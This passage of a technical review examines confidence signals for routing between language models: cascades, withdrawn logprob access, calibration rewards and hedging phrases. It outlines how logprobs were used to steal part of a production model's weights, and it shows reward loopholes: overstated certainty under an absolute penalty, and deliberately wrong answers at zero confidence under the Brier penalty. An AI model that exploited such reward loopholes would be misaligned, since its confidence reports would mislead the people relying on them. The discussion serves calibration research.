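Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate on average than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models gave no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest average gain was 0.43 points. Longer cascades have more thresholds to fit, so they are more likely to overfit. But even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget on four of the five benchmarks.

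Bouchard also derives a formula for how much a signal improves accuracy over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates. For two models, it is

gain = *s*(1 − *s*)(*A*ₛ − ½) − *l*(1 − *l*)(*A*ₗ − ½),

where *s* and *l* are the accuracies of the small and large models. *A*ₛ is the signal's AUROC for the small model's right answers, and *A*ₗ is the same signal's AUROC for the large model's right answers. A good signal therefore has a high *A*ₛ and a low *A*ₗ.

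Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large one 80%, and *A*ₛ is 0.75. If *A*ₗ is 0.60, the average gain is 0.24 × 0.25 − 0.16 × 0.10 = 0.044, or 4.4 points. If the signal mostly reflects how hard a question is for every model, *A*ₗ might also be 0.75. The gain is then only 2 points, although the signal detects the small model's errors just as well.

To test whether better signals would make longer cascades worthwhile, Bouchard simulated confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.9. In the chosen two-model cascades, the first model's real scores had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80. When the simulated scores reflected only whether each model's own answer was right, adding a third model gained 0.4 to 1.1 points on four benchmarks. When the scores also reflected difficulty shared by all the models, these gains disappeared, even though the AUROC was still 0.9.

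Extra models may be worth having as choices for a router even when they add little as further steps in a cascade. A router can send a hard query straight to an expensive model, whereas a cascade pays for every cheaper model it tries first. Guo and colleagues adapted two earlier routers to their system, RouteNLP, and found that the versions with two models cost 2.1 to 3.4 times as much as those with four. However, the two-model versions also lacked the cheapest model, which handled about half of the queries in RouteNLP's own simulation.

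## Working without access to token probabilities

UCCI and RouteNLP both read token probabilities from their smaller models. Developers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can do the same, but most of the newest commercial models don't return these probabilities. An application built on one of those models can instead sample several answers and compare them, or ask the model to state its confidence.

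### Which models return token probabilities

OpenAI withdrew token log probabilities (logprobs) in stages. Its documentation for GPT-5.2, which a user quoted in *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*, allowed logprobs only with the reasoning effort set to "none", which made the model answer without reasoning first. In January 2026, another user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the list of logprobs came back empty whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format. In tests that users ran in spring 2026 for the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of each token they wrote, but requests for two or more alternatives per token often ended in a server error. Without alternatives, an application can't compute entropy or the gap between the two most likely tokens, which UCCI needs.

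As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit the logprob settings. It also tells anyone who had turned reasoning off to use the "low" setting instead, which rules out the earlier workaround.

Google once promoted token log probabilities (logprobs) in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, which explains how to request them for each chosen token and up to 20 alternatives on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform. By April 2026, users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* were getting error messages instead. In summer 2026, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs. A reply said that the 3.X models no longer do and that this is intended. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, and this one doesn't settle whether Gemini 4, which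 came out in October, returns logprobs. New projects can't easily fall back on the 2.5 models, because since 18 September 2026 Google has limited those models to customers who had already used them.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026), describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude. It lists logprobs (token log probabilities) as "ignored" in requests and "always empty" in responses. The page refers developers to Anthropic's own interface for several missing features, such as prompt caching, but not for logprobs.

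Access to an open-weight model's token probabilities depends on the software that runs the model. Hugging Face's server returns the logprobs of the chosen tokens and of a set number of alternatives, according to the forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*. These are enough for the deferral rules based on token probabilities, but not for probes, which need the model's activations.

Developers also now have less control over temperature when they sample repeatedly. Lamb and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked better at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, but OpenAI tells developers to omit the temperature setting for GPT-6.2, and recent Claude models reject any value below 1.

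### Why providers might withhold them

Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply about Gemini explains why logprobs are unavailable. One of OpenAI's error messages states only that reasoning models don't support them. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user guesses that OpenAI wanted to hide information about special tokens.

Providers do have one known reason to be cautious about sharing logprobs: in 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that logprobs can reveal some of a model's parameters. A model computes its scores for tens of thousands of tokens by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers by a final matrix of weights. Across many prompts, the scores therefore vary in only as many independent directions as the list has entries, so anyone who collects the full scores can find the list's length by counting those directions.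 The interface studied in the paper returned only the top few logprobs, but users could recover the full scores because it let them raise any token's score until that token appeared among the top few.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the final weight matrix of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. But OpenAI still returned logprobs for GPT-4.1 in 2025, so the attack alone doesn't explain why later models don't return them.

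### What a probability means after reasoning

Even where logprobs are available, they mean something different when a model reasons before it answers. Suppose a model mistakenly writes "17 × 24 = 418" in its reasoning, then gives 418 as its answer with a probability of 0.99. The probability is high because the answer follows from the reasoning, and the correct answer, 408, would have had just as high a probability after correct working.

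The probability of an answer given only the question is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning).

If 60% of runs reach 408 and 40% reach 418, the probability of 408 is about 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.59. The logprob from a single run doesn't give this figure, so a developer can only estimate it by running the model repeatedly.

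In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained two Qwen models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers to maths problems. On similar problems, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. The models' stated confidence was about as badly calibrated, at 0.40 and 0.32. For Qwen3, token probabilities were better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones on these problems, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.66. On unfamiliar tasks they were no better than chance, at 0.50, while stated confidence scored 0.55. A developer without access to the token probabilities of a model like this may not be losing much.

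### Rewarding honest confidence

A model's stated confidence can be read from the text of a single response, but models that haven't been trained to state their confidence tend to give high numbers whatever they answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten responses to each maths question from Qwen3-8B and from small Gemma 4 and OLMo 3 models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. Most wrong answers also had high stated confidence.

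Training can improve this if the reward makes honesty the best strategy. A scoring rule is called strictly proper when stating the true probability, and nothing else, gives the best expected score. The Brier score is one such rule. Its penalty is (*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected penalty is

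*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *c*² − 2*pc* + *p* = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on *c*, and the squared term is zero only when *c* = *p*. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.21 when it states 70%, 0.25 when it states 50% and 0.30 when it states 100%.

Some penalties that look equally sensible fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *c* and *z*, the expected penalty in this example would be 0.7(1 − *c*) + 0.3*c* = 0.7 − 0.4*c*, which is lowest at *c* = 1. The model would learn to report certainty whenever its answer was more likely right than wrong.

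The Brier penalty has a loophole of its own when a model also chooses the answer. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets no penalty at all. RLCR, a training method that Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, closes the loophole by adding a point for a right answer, so the reward is *z* − (*c* − *z*)². Its expected value is

*p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

An honest model therefore gets an average reward of *p*². This reward increases as its answers become more likely to be right, and is zero if it gives wrong answers on purpose. Guo and colleagues' reward for deciding when to search is the same formula, written separately for right and wrong answers.

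During reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, each with reasoning, an answer and a confidence level. The training software scores the responses and makes those that score above the average for that question more likely.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Lee and Lee trained Qwen3-8B on maths with this reward, as did the September 2026 paper on confidence priors. Both then tested it on maths and on other tasks, such as factual questions. Lee and Lee's extension, RL-ARC, asks the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. After a right answer, RL-ARC penalises a gap between the two numbers, and after a wrong one it penalises confidence in the reasoning. The other paper's extension, CalibSFT, adds a stage of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The two papers used different questions, so the rows are comparable only within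 each half of the table.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lee and Lee** | | | | | |
| No extra training | 55.6% | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Reward for right answers only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Brier reward (RLCR) | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
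| **Confidence priors** | | | | | |
| No extra training | 59.3% | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64.2% | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Brier reward (RLCR) | 65.3% | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | 67.2% | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy on maths but worsened both accuracy and calibration on the other tasks. Compared with that method, the Brier reward at least halved the calibration error on maths, with little or no loss of accuracy. It also helped on unfamiliar tasks, but an error of 0.22 or 0.31 is still too large for a threshold that an application calculates from costs.

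Accuracy fell more in another model, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On maths, it got 59.5% right after training for right answers only, 52.1% with the Brier reward and 56.7% with RL-ARC.

With Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC closely resembled signal B in the first section. On unfamiliar tasks, its ECE was 0.16, compared with 0.50 after training for right answers only, but its AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance.

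In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result for the Brier score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on trivia and other factual questions, and tested it on school maths. The Brier reward reduced the ECE on factual questions from 0.42 to 0.16, but the ECE on maths was 0.33, about the same as the original model's 0.32. Asking the original model to reason about its uncertainty first lowered its ECE on maths to 0.22. The Brier reward did improve ranking on maths, raising the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.67.

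The researchers' own method replaces the right-or-wrong label with a smoother target. For each training question, they sample several answers, measure how widely the meanings spread, and convert the spread into a chance of error using a curve fitted to labelled answers. The reward depends on the distance between the model's stated uncertainty and this target. Plain distance is safe here because the target is a probability rather than a 0 or a 1. The method reached an ECE of 0.07 on factual questions and 0.03 on maths, with almost the same AUROC as the Brier reward. Repeated sampling takes place only during training, so users wait for only one answer and one statement of confidence. The researchers train the confidence in a separate step, so the answers don't change.

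An ECE of 0.03 on an unfamiliar task is impressive, but it comes from one small model and one test. Training on factual questions may have taught the model a level of confidence that happened to match its accuracy on school maths.

### Why confidence stays near a few values

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model generates, so a model that almost never outputs "30%" gets little training in using it. The September 2026 paper proves that the strength of the push towards a confidence value equals that value's current probability multiplied by the difference between its expected reward and the average reward.

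Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 90% confidence in 99 of 100 responses and 30% in the remaining one. The expected Brier penalty is 0.57 for stating 90% and 0.21 for stating 30%, which averages 0.566 across the responses. The push towards 30% is the probability of stating 30% multiplied by how far its penalty falls below the average, or 0.01 × (0.566 − 0.21) ≈ 0.0036. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.09, about 25 times as strong.

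After training with the Brier reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

CalibSFT first trains the model on the whole range of confidence values. The researchers sample 50 responses to each training question and give each a new confidence, halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result (1 or 0). If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, its right responses get 65% and its wrong ones 15%. The average is still 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 15% = 30%. The researchers then pick the same number of responses for each confidence value and fine-tune the model on them. The model learns the confidence from all of these responses, but the reasoning only from the correct ones.

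This method takes more compute than the paper's headline comparison suggests. The fine-tuning takes 6.9% as many GPU-hours as the reinforcement learning, but collecting the 50 responses takes about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 for the reinforcement learning. A version with ten responses needs about 32. The method also doesn't eliminate overconfidence on every task. On one set of factual questions, the ECE fell only from 0.52 to 0.31.

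### Routing by stated confidence

The savings from this paper's routing test, averaged in the previous section, varied widely between training methods. Qwen3-8B, running locally, answered 4,828 maths questions and passed those where its confidence fell below a threshold to the larger Qwen3.7-Flash. The researchers set the threshold on half of the questions, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The threshold had to keep the share of questions that only Qwen3-8B got wrong below 2%, with 95% confidence. Sending every question to Qwen3.7-Flash gave 82.58% accuracy.

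The table compares four ways of training the local model with reinforcement learning, each with and without CalibSFT beforehand.

| Reinforcement learning | Deferred, without CalibSFT | Deferred, with CalibSFT | Accuracy, without | Accuracy, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 45.9% | 39.2% | 83.33% | 82.47% |
| ReDoubt | 43.1% | 36.3% | 83.24% | 82.60% |
| CoCA | 98.7% | 51.2% | 82.61% | 82.42% |
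| DCPO | 82.9% | 33.3% | 82.64% | 82.80% |

With DCPO and CalibSFT, the local model answered two thirds of the questions itself, and the system was as accurate as the large model alone. Most of the average reduction in deferrals came from CoCA and DCPO, which had previously deferred nearly every question. For the other two methods, deferrals fell by about 7 points and accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

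The system with DCPO deferred a third of the questions to the large model but saved only 43.5% of the large model's tokens. The deferred questions therefore took about 1.7 times as many tokens as the average question, which makes sense if the local model was deferring the hard ones. The 43.5% leaves out the local model's computation, as does Kotte's reported cost.

All of these questions were about maths, which the local model had trained on. In a related test, the model could decline to answer, and researchers looked for thresholds that kept the error rate among accepted answers below 20%. On unfamiliar tasks, none of five reinforcement learning methods let the model answer any questions within that limit. Adding CalibSFT let it answer 17% to 23% of the questions, while a perfect ranking would have let it answer 54.5%.

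### Phrases of doubt

A model can also express doubt in words, such as "I think" or "it is likely that". Readers interpret such phrases differently, but software could still use them as a signal if each model used them consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models do this, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions.

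One study estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more responses to the same question and counting how many did not contradict it. It then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase. If sentences with "I think" average 0.7 on one set of trivia questions, the phrase should also indicate a confidence of about 0.7 on new trivia questions and, ideally, on other tasks.

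The averages were off by 0.08 to 0.16 within a task, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 across tasks. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a developer would have to work out again what its phrases mean for each kind of question.

The phrases also differed little in value. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error within a task, 0.08, but its phrases' values typically varied by only about 8% of their average, so assigning the same confidence to every sentence might have been nearly as accurate.

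For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. An application could therefore treat any hedge as a reason to check an answer, but shouldn't rely on a difference between "perhaps" and "I think". Liu and Cohan measured agreement with the model's other samples, not with the truth.

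Stated confidence is more informative as a number than as a word, at least after training. When CalibSFT trained Qwen3-8B to state its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high", the model's AUROC on maths was 0.80 and its ECE 0.16. With probabilities in steps of 0.01, the AUROC was 0.86 and the ECE 0.09. On unfamiliar tasks the advantage was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.71 for numbers and 0.68 for words, and an ECE of 0.18 for numbers and 0.20 for words.
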